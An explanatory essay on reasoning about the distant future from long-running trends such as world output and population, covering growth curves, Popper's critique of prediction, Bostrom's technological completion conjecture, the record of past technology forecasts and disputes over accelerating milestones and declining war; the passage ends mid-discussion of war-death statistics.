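# Long-range trend arguments that do not depend on specific technologies, and what they can show about the distant future

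## What a long-range trend argument is

A long-range trend argument uses a pattern that has lasted for centuries or longer to support a claim about the distant future. The pattern is usually in a measurable quantity, such as world population or gross world product (GWP), the value of all the goods and services the world produces in a year. The argument doesn't depend on any particular invention, so someone can hold that the world of the year 3000 will be richer than today's without predicting what engineers will have built by then.

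One example of a long-range trend argument starts from the premises that world output has grown for thousands of years, that the cause of that growth is still at work, and that no limit is close. The conclusion is that output a thousand years from now will be far larger and the people alive then will be far better off.

Few people plan over such a horizon (the number of years ahead that a claim reaches), but Karnofsky gives two reasons to think about it in *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?* He argues that far more people will probably live over the coming billions of years than over the next few generations, and that some present actions, such as lowering the risk of a catastrophe that ends civilisation, could matter to all of them. He also thinks the long view corrects our habit of seeing rapid growth as normal. It feels normal because it began before anyone now alive was born, but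 it covers only a small part of human history.

### Four premises

The example contains four separate claims, and any one of them can be false while the others are true:

1. A past pattern: output really has grown over thousands of years.
2. A persisting cause: whatever made it grow will go on working.
3. No limit before the horizon: nothing will stop the growth within the next thousand years.
4. A link: more output means that people are better off.

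The evidence for the past pattern is strong in outline but weak in detail. Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) puts gross world product (GWP) at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE and $73.6 trillion in 2019, both in 1990 dollars, a rise of about 46,000 times. The starting figure was calculated rather than measured, by multiplying four million people by an estimated bare subsistence income of $400 each. Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run* begins only in the year 1, and it still joins three datasets and rounds the values before 1990 because the underlying numbers are uncertain. If the early figures were wrong by a factor of two, GWP would still have risen tens of thousands of times, but the error could matter a good deal to someone who wants to know the exact shape of the curve.

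A long trend can end when its cause weakens, as happened with world population. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted a curve to population since the birth of Jesus and projected that it would become infinite in 2026. Instead, the growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had fallen by half by the time Roodman wrote. He explains that through most of history, better ways of growing wheat or raising sheep led to more people. But over roughly the last century, women in most of the world have had fewer children while living standards have risen. Von Foerster needed to know why people had large families, and a longer run of population figures would not have helped him much.

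Limits are hard to see in the data until growth comes near them. In the standard model of limited growth, which *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) traces to Pierre-François Verhulst, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the maximum that the population has reached, so a population at 1% of its maximum still grows at 99% of its unhindered rate. The premise that growth has no limit therefore needs support from outside the data series, for instance from physics or ecology. How much support it needs depends on the period the claim covers. A limit that growth would reach in 5,000 years would undermine a claim about the next 10,000 years but not one about the next 1,000.

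The link is the premise that people most often leave unstated. It did not hold for most of the twelve thousand years in Roodman's series, because extra output supported a larger population and the typical person stayed near subsistence. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) argues more generally that nothing in the concept of growing technical capability guarantees better lives, and that even if the two have gone together in the past, they may not in the future. Bostrom therefore prefers the neutral phrase "technological development" to "progress".

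Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) argue in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* that which quantity someone ought to track depends partly on ethics. Population size matters to someone who cares about total welfare, but much less to someone who cares about average welfare. Someone who cares most about the badly off will look at inequality. Baum and colleagues also cite an estimate that 68 billion animals were slaughtered for food in 2012, and they think it plausible that farmed animals suffer so much that the total value of the present world, counting them, is negative. On that view, output could rise for a long time while the world got worse.

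### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate, so a quantity always takes the same time to double, however large it gets. That time is roughly 70 divided by the percentage rate, so a quantity growing at 2% a year doubles about every 35 years.

In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises with size. In the simplest case, which von Foerster used for population, the rate is proportional to size, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 100 years, the next takes 50, then 25, then 12.5, and the total never exceeds 200 years, however many doublings there are. Unlike an exponential curve, a hyperbolic curve therefore reaches infinity at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity.

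A single equation covers both cases. In a comment on the forum post *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman writes it roughly as g = s × y^B, where g is the growth rate, y is the size of the economy or population, and s and B are constants. If B is 0, size has no effect on the rate and growth is exponential. If B is 1, the result is von Foerster's curve. With any B above 0, y reaches infinity at a finite date. Roodman estimates that B is about 0.55 for GWP since 10,000 BCE, which means each doubling takes about 68% as long as the last.

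Actual doubling times have shrunk enormously. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, described the history of world output as a few long periods, or growth modes, each with its own typical doubling time. Human Progress, an advocacy website, gives average growth rates since 1500, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects growth of 3.1% in 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026). Converting the percentage rates into doubling times gives:

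| Period | Doubling time of world output | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting, from about 2 million BCE | 224,000 years | Hanson's fitted curve |
| Farming, dominant from about 4900 BCE | 909 years | Hanson's fitted curve |
| 1500–1820 | about 230 years | 0.3% a year, Human Progress |
| 1820–1900 | about 54 years | 1.3% a year, Human Progress |
| 1900–2018 | about 23 years | just over 3% a year, Human Progress |
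| 2026 | about 23 years | 3.1% forecast by the IMF, Khaleej Times |

Hanson also fitted a doubling time for industry, 6.3 years in one version of his model and 15 in another. Both imply faster growth than was measured over the past century, and he interprets the 6.3-year figure as the doubling time of a growth mode that had not yet fully taken over.

The last two rows are the same, which causes much of the disagreement about what comes next. Growth since 1900 looks close to exponential, but growth across the whole table accelerates. That acceleration might follow one smooth hyperbolic curve or, as Hanson argues, a few exponential stretches with jumps between them.

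Charts of such series nearly always use a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances represent equal multiples, so the step from $1 billion to $10 billion is as tall as the step from $10 billion to $100 billion. Exponential growth is a straight line on this scale, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. Hyperbolic growth curves upward even on this scale. On an ordinary scale the two are easy to confuse because both look like a long flat stretch with a spike at the end.

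Roodman plotted gross world product on a logarithmic scale with a best-fitting straight line, and the fit is poor because growth was not steady. Gross world product rose 46,000-fold over twelve thousand years, which is about 15.5 doublings. At a steady pace, each doubling would have taken about 776 years, but the most recent one took 19, from 2000 to 2019. Yakovenko finds a similar pattern in population, with points that lie close to a straight line from 10,000 to 3000 BCE and then rise above it.

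### Four kinds of conclusion

A trend might support conclusions other than "output will be far larger." Conclusions about the distant future come in four kinds, and evidence that is good enough for one kind can be useless for another.

A conclusion about direction is a claim that some quantity will be higher or lower than it is now. It is the least demanding kind of conclusion because it can be correct even if the estimates of the growth rate and the shape of the curve are badly wrong, since exponential, hyperbolic and steady growth all lead upward. It does require that the cause keep acting in the same direction, and that no collapse or reversal outweigh it before the date in question.

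A conclusion about level gives a number as well as a direction, and small errors in the growth rate compound over time. In a passage drafted in 2007, Bostrom calculated that the world economy would be seven times larger by 2050 and almost 50 times larger by 2100 if it kept growing at the pace of the previous half-century. Those multiples imply growth of between 4% and 5% a year. At the 3.1% that the IMF expects for 2026, the multiples would be about 3.7 and 17. The economy still grows at the lower rate, but the multiple for 2100 differs by a factor of about three after less than a century.

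Dates are harder still to forecast, because they depend on the exact curve and on nothing changing it. Roodman's fitted model of GWP reaches infinity in 2047, give or take 16 years. That range allows for the randomness of history and for imprecise estimates of the model's constants, but not for the chance that the model is wrong. Roodman himself reports that growth since 1990 has been slower and steadier than the model predicts from earlier history. Population growth shows that a curve can fit three centuries of data well and still give a date that is useless as a forecast. Yakovenko refits von Foerster's curve to the years 1700 to 2000 and gets a singularity in 2030, very near the original 2026. Since 2000 the data have fallen below the curve, and he now predicts that population will peak at about 8.2 billion around 2030, when the old curve goes to infinity. (His data already showed 8.06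 billion in 2023.)

The remaining kind concerns the final state, regardless of how quickly or when it is reached. "Humanity will eventually go extinct" is an example. Supporting such a claim requires an argument that the various possible paths lead to the same state and that it is an absorbing state, meaning one that is never left once reached.

### Why distance need not defeat prediction

Bostrom argues that predictability does not necessarily fall with distance, so claims about final states need not be the most speculative, even though they reach the furthest. He gives the example of a traveller whose location may be very hard to predict one hour after she sets out, though it may be quite safe to say that she will be at her destination after five. He suggests that the very long-term future may similarly be comparatively easy to predict, because cosmology applies to it.

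The example works because the traveller has a destination and will stay there for a while. Applying it to history requires an equivalent, some process that leads many different paths to the same outcome. Besides cosmology, Bostrom proposes his technological completion conjecture, which holds that continued research eventually yields every important capability that is possible. Without some such process, history is like a traveller with no destination, whose location is harder to predict five hours ahead than one hour ahead.

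A prediction can also be useful when it falls well short of naming the outcome. Bostrom points out that the future is already predictable to some degree if someone can rule out even one scenario, or has a sound reason to think one scenario more likely than another. He is answering Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz, who held that preparing for the future does not require accurate prediction and that learning from experience and resilient institutions matter more. He replies that learning from experience helps only if the lessons will still apply, which is itself a prediction.

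Bostrom sorts the possible futures of humanity into four families and asks how each fares as the timescale grows:

- Extinction, in the sense of dying out with no successor. The chance that it has happened by a given date can only rise as the date moves further off. It need not rise to certainty, because the yearly risk might become very small once a civilisation has survived its most dangerous centuries or spread to other planets.
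- Recurrent collapse, an endless cycle in which civilisation falls and recovers. Whatever causes the collapses must be too strong for any civilisation to overcome and too weak to kill everyone, every time. If each cycle had a 10% chance of breaking the pattern (an invented figure), the chance that it was still going after 50 cycles would be about half of one percent.
- Plateau, in which development levels off at or not far above the present level and stays there. Bostrom gives this slightly better odds of lasting than recurrent collapse, since a very stable political system with strong powers of surveillance might hold everything still. But a refusal to develop further would have to be worldwide and permanent.
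- Posthumanity, a condition radically unlike the present one. The chance of having reached it at some point also rises with time, though a civilisation could fall back from it, which is not true of extinction.

So the two middle families become less likely the further ahead one looks, leaving extinction and posthumanity. The argument reaches this conclusion about final states without specifying a growth rate or a date. Baum and colleagues instead divide the possibilities into status quo, catastrophe, technological transformation and expansion into space, and allow one future to belong to several classes. They also judge that the status quo is unlikely to last into the distant future.

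Part of the result comes from the definitions, however. Bostrom calls a condition posthuman if at least one of the following is true: the population exceeds a trillion, life expectancy exceeds 500 years, a large share of people have mental abilities well beyond today's human maximum, most people have near-complete control over what they perceive, psychological suffering has become rare, or some other change of similar size has occurred. A trillion people is only about seven doublings from today's population. It would be surprising if a civilisation that survived and kept developing for tens of thousands of years met none of these conditions. Bostrom admits that the definition is vague and somewhat arbitrary. It also covers both very good and very bad futures, since a trillion people living in misery would qualify.

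## When to reason from trends instead of particular technologies

The trend argument for a far richer world in the year 3000 does not refer to any particular invention. Someone could instead defend the same conclusion by arguing that specific inventions, such as fusion power or robots that do most physical work, will arrive and bring it about. This second argument describes the same future in more detail. A forecaster has to choose between the two before fitting any curves, because the choice determines which evidence is relevant.

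The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, define technology forecasting as predicting when someone will invent a useful machine, material or process, how well it will work, or how fast it will spread. Such a forecast can fail because the invention is harder than it looked, or because a rival does the same job more cheaply. A claim about total output still holds in both cases, as long as something else makes up the lost output. But it lacks detail, so it is little help to someone deciding what to build or regulate.

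### Popper's argument

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history at all. His target was what he called historicism, the view that social science should aim to predict history by finding the laws or trends beneath it. Marxism was his main example. He summed up his case in five steps in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), and the online essay *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives* relies on them in attacking attempts to plan for the distant future:

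1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore no science of history can do for societies what theoretical physics does for matter.
5. Therefore historicists are pursuing an impossible aim.

The argument depends mostly on step 2. Popper wrote that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". If someone could state in 2026 a theory that physicists will discover in 2060, it would not be a discovery of 2060. Popper also gave a more formal version, for which he credited a suggestion from Alan Turing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, it holds that no scientific predictor, human or otherwise, can predict its own future results, so no society can scientifically predict what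 it will come to know.

The inventions of the distant future are hard to list because some may depend on science that nobody has yet. Nobody in 1800 could have forecast the transistor, for example, because describing one requires physics that was unknown then.

It is less clear that step 3 follows. Some features of the future depend much more on how much people discover, or on whether they keep discovering things, than on what they discover. Nobody can write out next year's patents without first making the inventions, but a patent office can still plan its staffing by assuming that about as many applications will arrive as last year. Popper accepted a limit of this kind. He said that his argument rules out predicting historical developments only to the extent that the growth of knowledge may influence them, and that economists can still test their theories by predicting what will happen under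 stated conditions.

### Trends are not laws

Popper also objected to extrapolating trends, which the patent office does instead of naming future inventions. Unlike a scientific law, which holds everywhere and always, a trend describes one stretch of history and lasts only as long as the conditions that produced it. The number of patent applications would collapse if governments abolished patents or firms stopped paying for research. Similarly, a child who grows a foot a year for two years will not keep growing at that rate until she is fifty, because she stops growing when she becomes an adult.

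Popper argued that a trend needs explaining and so cannot support an unconditional forecast. He did not deny that trends exist or that noticing them can be useful.

Historicists often answered critics by pointing out that astronomers predict eclipses centuries ahead. The essay against longtermism gives more extreme examples, including a predicted collision between two moons of Uranus in a million years. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper's explanation is that astronomers combine laws with a description of the present, and that this works over long periods only for systems that are isolated, stationary and recurrent. The solar system nearly meets these conditions, but human society does not, because it keeps changing in ways that do not repeat.

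The two objections leave a forecaster with few good options, because naming future inventions means claiming knowledge that nobody has yet, and no law guarantees that a trend will continue.

### What survives of the objection

Max Daniel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, replied to the argument in an online discussion by pointing to climate change. The climate of 2100 depends partly on how cheap batteries become and how far countries cut their emissions. Both depend on future knowledge, so in Popper's sense nobody can predict them, yet few people conclude that governments should do nothing. Daniel suggested that climate planners may need only conditional predictions ("if this happens, that will follow"), which Popper allows. If so, people thinking about the longer term can use them too. He thought that forecasting advanced AI is harder than forecasting the climate but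 not a different kind of problem.

*Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives* replies that forecasting AI is a different kind of problem from forecasting the climate. Climate forecasts use physical laws, such as the greenhouse effect and the Clausius–Clapeyron relation, which links temperature to the amount of water vapour that air can hold. Forecasts of AI use trends such as Moore's law, which, despite its name, is only an observed pattern in which the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals.

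The essay is right about the physics, but physics is only part of a climate forecast. Physical laws help scientists work out how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide would cause. To estimate how much carbon dioxide people will emit by 2100, forecasters have to make assumptions about population, output and technology. A temperature projection for 2100 therefore applies physical laws to an assumed social trend. The projection is still useful, so Daniel is right that planning can rest on conditional predictions.

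The essay's point still matters, because climate scientists have a well-tested link between the condition and the result. Someone who extrapolates gross world product needs a link too. The nearest equivalent is a mechanism, the causal process that produces the trend and without which the trend would end. Economic mechanisms are much less well tested than the greenhouse effect, so conclusions that rest on them deserve less confidence.

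Could a mechanism of this kind ever amount to a law? The philosopher Hudelson, defending Marx in 1980, argued that Popper had not shown that laws of social development are impossible or unknowable. Even if he is right, that does not show that anyone has found such a law.

In *Popper vs macrohistory*, a talk to the Oxford Karl Popper Society, Sandberg (2021) discussed where Popper's critique goes too far and in what sense researchers can study macrohistory, the large patterns of the past, in a falsifiable way. Some claims about such patterns are falsifiable. The 1960 population forecast, for example, was precise enough for later population figures to refute it. "Societies tend to become more complex" is much harder to refute unless someone specifies how to measure complexity and by when it should have risen. Nobody alive can check a claim about the year 12,000, so the only available test is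 whether the same reasoning gives correct predictions for nearer dates.

Popper's argument still allows a conditional trend argument, in which output will be higher if the causes of growth keep working and nothing blocks them. Turning this into a forecast requires a separate argument that the causes will last, with an estimate of how likely that is. Step 2 of Popper's argument also doesn't rule out forecasting an invention whose scientific basis people already understand. In 1950, for example, people didn't need new laws of physics to foresee that a rocket could reach the Moon.

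### The technological completion conjecture

Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is a way to reason about future technology without guessing which inventions come next. It is the claim that if scientific and technological development does not effectively stop, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. A capability is something people can do, such as crossing an ocean in a day. Jet aircraft provide that capability, but other technologies might too.

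He compares research to pouring sand into a large box. Where the sand is poured determines where it piles up first, but if the pouring continues, the whole box fills. Similarly, funding decisions affect which capabilities arrive early. A neglected capability may still arrive later by an indirect route, or better instruments and deeper understanding may make the direct route so easy that little effort is needed.

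Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult to achieve with any amount of effort. Or it might depend on a single technology that people could develop but never do, even though other research continues, for example because of a permanent worldwide ban. Separately, even if the conjecture is true, we might learn nothing from it about the actual future, because research might stop before people develop all the capabilities it covers.

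The conjecture also gives no date. If people still lacked some capability in the year 5000, a defender could say that they had not tried for long enough. This makes the conjecture hard to refute. It is more useful for conclusions about final states than for claims about a particular century, which also require an estimate of speed. It is also compatible with a good deal of accident along the way. Bostrom allows that if history were rerun, the Industrial Revolution might come at another time and place, or there might be only a slow trickle of invention.

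Applying the conjecture still requires knowing which capabilities are possible. To work this out, Bostrom relies on what the engineer Eric Drexler calls theoretical applied science, which uses simulation and established physical laws to study systems that nobody can yet build. Because this method applies existing knowledge, it does not conflict with Popper's step 2. Bostrom accepts that it will not settle every question of feasibility. It can also produce only a partial list of possible capabilities, since later discoveries may reveal some that nobody has thought of.

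Even a complete list of future capabilities would not show whether people will use them, or how. Bostrom says the results may depend on laws, culture, individual choices, chance and the order in which technologies arrive. Suppose people will eventually be able both to engineer deadly viruses and to stop any epidemic within days. The conjecture covers both capabilities, but if the viruses come a century before the defence, the result could be a catastrophe bad enough to end the research the conjecture depends on.

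### Many routes to one result

A broad prediction is also more likely to be right when any of several technologies could make it true. Suppose that five technologies could each make energy very cheap, and that each has an independent 30% chance of succeeding before the horizon. (These figures are invented.) The chance that all five fail is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so a prediction of very cheap energy has about an 83% chance of being right, while a prediction that a particular one of the five will succeed has a 30% chance. With ten such technologies, the chance of very cheap energy would be about 97%.

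Adding detail to a story about the future makes it easier to picture but less likely to happen. If a scenario needs five inventions, and each independently has an 80% chance of arriving, the chance that all five arrive is about 33%.

The 83% figure depends heavily on the five energy technologies succeeding or failing independently. Suppose instead that all five need the same new material, and that there is a 40% chance that anyone can make it. To keep each technology's overall chance at 30%, each must have a 75% chance of succeeding if the material can be made, since 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3. At least one technology is then almost certain to succeed if the material can be made, but all five fail if it can't. The chance of cheap energy is therefore about 40%, so the four extra technologies add 10 percentage points instead of 53.

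| Chance that the shared requirement holds | Chance that each route works if it holds | Chance that at least one of five routes works |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no shared obstacle) | 30% | 83% |
| 80% | 37.5% | 72% |
| 60% | 50% | 58% |
| 40% | 75% | 40% |
| 30% | 100% | 30% |

Each technology has a 30% chance in every row. The total cannot exceed the chance that the shared requirement holds, however many routes there are.

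Life insurers can forecast the number of deaths among a million customers without knowing who will die, because most deaths have separate causes. An epidemic makes the forecast wrong because it affects many customers at once. Population growth also had a shared requirement, because better farming led to more people only while families used the extra food to raise more children.

A long list of routes is weak evidence until someone has checked what the routes have in common. For world output, the obvious shared requirements are a supply of people or machines that can do research, enough energy, and the absence of a worldwide catastrophe. Dependence between routes can also make it more likely that at least one succeeds than if they were independent, because researchers may respond to the failure of one approach by moving to another, which improves the second approach's chances.

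### How forecasts of named technologies have turned out

Some technology forecasts are old enough to check. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely before the end of the century.

In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts score the list of forecasts. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, reports that the experts independently rated each forecast from 1 (a remarkable prediction that had come true) to 5 (a baffling one), with 3 meaning "not yet". Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% met that standard.

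The four best-rated forecasts were cheap high-capacity communication, widespread use of computers in business, satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and many uses for lasers. The four worst were cheap and effective ground-based missile defence, human hibernation for hours or days, human hibernation for months or years, and the use of nuclear explosives for jobs such as mining and generating power. Nuclear explosives already existed in 1967, so that last forecast was wrong mainly about how people would use them.

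*What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* covers forecasts in nine fields, from aerospace and defence to health, materials and lifestyle. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, compared with no more than 50% in any other field.

Kahn and Wiener had expected to do far better. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on the list. Muehlhauser concludes that they probably did not mean anything weaker, because they also listed 25 "less likely" innovations at odds that imply a chance of up to about 83% each, so they must have thought the innovations on the main list were likelier than that. He also gives reasons to be cautious about the score. Many forecasts were vague, nobody polled other experts in 1967 to find out which ones seemed obvious then, and Kahn and Wiener said elsewhere in the book that they were not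 trying to predict any particular aspect of the future.

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) used a stricter test and found similar results. It counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened within the range of dates given or, for a single date, within 30% of the forecast's length on either side. A ten-year forecast could therefore miss by three years. By this test, 12 of the 32 forecasts from *The Year 2000* that Mullins could check were successful, as were 11 of 61 from a 1964 study by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. Across all the documents, 47 of 128 technology forecasts (37%) succeeded. Forecasts about the economy did worse, at 17 of 91 (19%), so choosing a broader subject doesn't necessarily make a forecast more accurate.

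The method behind a forecast may matter more. Mullins found that 38 of 80 forecasts from quantitative trend analysis succeeded, compared with 10 of 61 from expert opinion. But nearly all the expert forecasts came from the 1964 RAND study, and half of the successful trend forecasts came from a single NASA document, so the gap could partly reflect differences between those documents.

Albright also credits trends for the accuracy of the computing forecasts. By 1967 it was obvious that the technologies behind computers and communication were getting steadily cheaper and more capable. He suggests that the trend sustained itself, because falling costs let more people experiment, and their innovations kept the improvement going. If he is right, Kahn and Wiener's best forecasts relied on an underlying trend, even though they named particular technologies.

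That explanation is easier to give in hindsight than it would have been to use in 1967. Transport, medicines and new materials had also advanced quickly in the decades before, and anyone who projected their pace forward would have expected more than happened. To judge whether a field would keep improving, a forecaster also needed to know what was driving the improvement.

### What abstraction leaves out

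Reasoning only from trends can also leave out some important technologies that are foreseeable. In *The Economics of Science Fiction*, Hanson complains that economists who look more than a few years ahead almost always ignore specific technologies and consider the economy as a whole, assuming it will keep working much as it does now. He says the people who do think carefully about future machines often combine sensible engineering with laughable economics. He wants economists to work out how technologies whose outlines are already visible would affect society.

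One of his examples is machine intelligence. At first, computers are expensive and do only the few jobs in which they have the greatest advantage over people. They make human workers more productive, so wages rise as computers improve. Later, computers become cheap enough to do most jobs, and wages can fall as fast as computer prices, even while the economy grows at least ten times faster than before. Someone who extrapolated wages from the early period would get the direction wrong, while someone who forecast only that total output would rise would be right.

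The poor record of technology forecasts is a reason to be careful with this approach, but it weakens Hanson's analysis of wages less than it might seem to. Kahn and Wiener predicted what would happen by 2000, while Hanson's analysis is conditional, which is the kind of social prediction that Popper allowed. It would be useful even if nobody could say when machines will be able to do most jobs, or whether they ever will.

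### A test for bringing a technology back in

A practical test is to ask how likely the conclusion would be if the technology arrived before the horizon, and how likely it would be if the technology never arrived. If the two answers are close, the technology can stay out of the argument. If they are far apart, it has to come back in, with an estimate of how likely it is to arrive. In symbols, where C is the conclusion and T is the arrival of the technology:

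P(C) = P(T) × P(C given T) + P(not T) × P(C given not T)

Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that average wages will be higher in 2300 than today (again, the figures are invented). Better batteries might raise that to 82%. The chance would then be between 80% and 82% however likely better batteries are, so there is no need to forecast them. Machines that can do every job might lower the chance to 20%. If such machines have a 10% chance of arriving by 2300, the overall chance of higher wages is 74%. If they have a 50% chance, it is 50%. Anyone who argues about future wages without mentioning these machines is in effect assuming that they won't arrive.

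A technology is most likely to make a large difference when it affects something common to all the routes to a result, or when it changes the mechanism behind the trend. According to Hanson, a technology could move the world economy early into a much faster period of growth only if it greatly raised the return on even the worst investment that people would expect to make. It would therefore have to improve almost every form of capital, and better lasers, for example, would improve far too few.

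Breadth matters much less for other conclusions. A single engineered virus could cause human extinction, so an argument that humanity will survive for ten thousand years can't ignore such viruses just because they would have little effect on economic growth. Predicting when something will happen, or whether a defence will arrive before a weapon, nearly always requires naming the technologies involved.

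Forecasters cannot run the test on a technology that nobody has thought of. The best they can do is to be less confident that present conditions will last, and to lower that confidence further for longer horizons, which give people more time to discover something that changes those conditions.

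## Choosing a quantity and checking that there is a trend

Anyone who reasons from a trend first has to show that history contains one. The same centuries can show a rise, a fall or no change at all, depending on four choices:

- The measure. "War" could mean the number of wars, the number of soldiers killed, or the number of times one state used force against another.
- The start date. A series that begins at an unusually bad moment will probably improve afterwards.
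- The unit, absolute or per person. War deaths can rise while deaths per person fall, if population grows faster.
- The timing of the choice. Someone who picks a measure after seeing how several of them turned out can usually find one that moves the right way.

These choices matter a great deal in the long-running disputes over whether major historical events are arriving ever faster and whether war has declined.

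### Milestones that arrive ever faster

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that technological change is speeding up so much that it will transform human life within decades, an event he calls the Singularity. Part of his evidence was a list of 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the Internet, that the physicist Theodore Modis had published in 2002.

*Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024) describes how Modis built the list of milestones by taking events from thirteen sources, grouping them into clusters, and giving each cluster an average date. The gaps between milestones shrink from 5.5 billion years at the start of the list to 45 years at the end.

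He then used the gaps to estimate how much complexity each milestone added to the world. He assumed that a milestone's importance equals the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone, and that all the milestones are equally important. It follows that

complexity added = constant ÷ years until the next milestone

A milestone followed by a 50-year gap counts ten times as much as one followed by a 500-year gap. Nobody measured complexity separately, so saying that complexity rises is only another way of saying that the gaps shrink.

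The result also depends on how finely the list divides history. Modis dates the industrial revolution to about 1777 and modern physics to 1900, a gap of 123 years. Adding the telegraph as a milestone in 1840 would cut the gap after the industrial revolution to 63 years and roughly double the complexity attributed to that revolution.

People rarely divide the distant past as finely as the recent past. One of Modis's milestones combines the Cambrian explosion (a burst of new animal types) with the first trees, insects and reptiles, a span of more than 200 million years, but the transistor and the Internet belong to separate milestones. We have more evidence about recent events, remember them better, and can see more differences between them.

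Counting Modis's milestones by age shows how large this effect could be. In the table, each period is ten times as long as the one below it, and a milestone exactly on a boundary counts in the older period.

| Years before 2000 | Milestones | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion to 10 billion | 3 | Origin of life on Earth |
| 100 million to 1 billion | 3 | First mammals and birds |
| 10 million to 100 million | 3 | First hominids |
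| 1 million to 10 million | 2 | First stone tools |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 4 | Domestication of fire |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 3 | Agriculture |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 3 | The wheel and writing |
| 100 to 1,000 | 3 | Industrial revolution |

One explanation for this pattern is that important events really have come faster and faster. Another is that they have come at a steady pace, but people are less likely to list older ones. Suppose an event from 1,000 years ago is a tenth as likely to make the list as one from 100 years ago. The older period is ten times as long, so the two effects cancel and each period has about the same number of listed milestones.

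We can't tell from the list which explanation is right. Lists written centuries ago might help, because if memory causes the crowding, the milestones in a list from 1500 should crowd towards 1500.

Kurzweil's plot of the milestones has a related problem. He used logarithmic scales for both the gaps between milestones and the number of years before the present, and the points fall close to a straight line. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), Kevin Drum extended the line and found that the Singularity should already be imminent, not 40 years away. Kurzweil replied that extending a plot with two logarithmic scales isn't valid, and that exponential growth has to be shown against an ordinary time axis.

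He is right, but his reply also makes the original chart less impressive. If each gap is proportional to the milestone's age, the gaps must shrink to zero at whatever year the author treats as the present. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) still uses the list as data but counts back from 2020. Moving the starting point by 20 years greatly changes the age of the Internet, though it has a negligible effect on the age of the Milky Way.

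### Do thirteen lists make the evidence better?

The main defence of the milestones is that several independent lists agree. With thirteen sources, the acceleration is much less likely to reflect Modis's own interests than if he had chosen all the events himself, although Singularity Weblog's *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity* points out that he was one of the thirteen.

But averaging removes only the errors that differ from one source to another. The people who wrote these lists all worked in roughly the same period, with the same gaps in the fossil record and many of the same history books. If they all gave too much space to recent events, so does the average. Before Kurzweil's book appeared, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2000) raised a similar worry in *Postscript Re*, asking whether such trends can predict anything or whether people are just joining dots they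 chose arbitrarily.

Modis himself rejects Kurzweil's conclusion. He fitted two curves to the milestones, an exponential and a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and eventually levels off. Both fitted about equally well, except that the exponential overestimated the most recent point. The exponential implied five new milestones, in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, whereas the logistic curve implied that the next two would come in about 2033 and 2078. Modis reports that none of the five has appeared, and he concludes that change is now at its fastest and will soon slow down. He had argued in an earlier chapter, *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, that natural growth that looks exponential always turns out to follow an S-curve.

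The missing milestones are weak evidence against the exponential forecast. Modis had already predicted a slowdown when he judged that nothing since the 1990s was important enough to count. He suggests that advances in AI, robotics and other fields might together make up the milestone of 2033, but a supporter of Kurzweil could date the same cluster earlier. Modis's own forecast relies on the same 28 dates, so if the acceleration comes from the way people remember history, there is no reason to trust the peak either.

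### Has war declined?

Wars are easier to define than milestones, and historians have counted them more systematically. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that a person's chance of dying violently has fallen greatly over the centuries. *An End to War?*, from Ohio State University's Mershon Center, lists the causes he proposed, including the modern state, commerce and a more cosmopolitan outlook. Part of his case is the "long peace", the historian John Lewis Gaddis's name for the absence of large-scale war since 1945.

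Even counting the dead requires a choice of measure. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the Taiping rebellion in nineteenth-century China. Historians commonly estimate that about 20 million people died, including from famine and disease. The widely used Correlates of War database records about 111,000 battle deaths for one phase of the war and no figure for the other. Battle deaths are easier to count consistently, but they leave out most of the people who died.

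The choice of unit can reverse a comparison. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) gives middle estimates of 13 million deaths for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China and 73 million for the Second World War. The Second World War killed more than five times as many people, but the rebellion killed a larger share of the people then alive, about 5.4% compared with 3.2%. Someone using deaths per person could conclude that the worst wars have become less deadly. But the 13 million figure is very uncertain. It comes partly from a fall in the number of people in Chinese tax records, which could have happened because there were fewer officials to count them. Cirillo and Taleb think the true figure could be ten times smaller.

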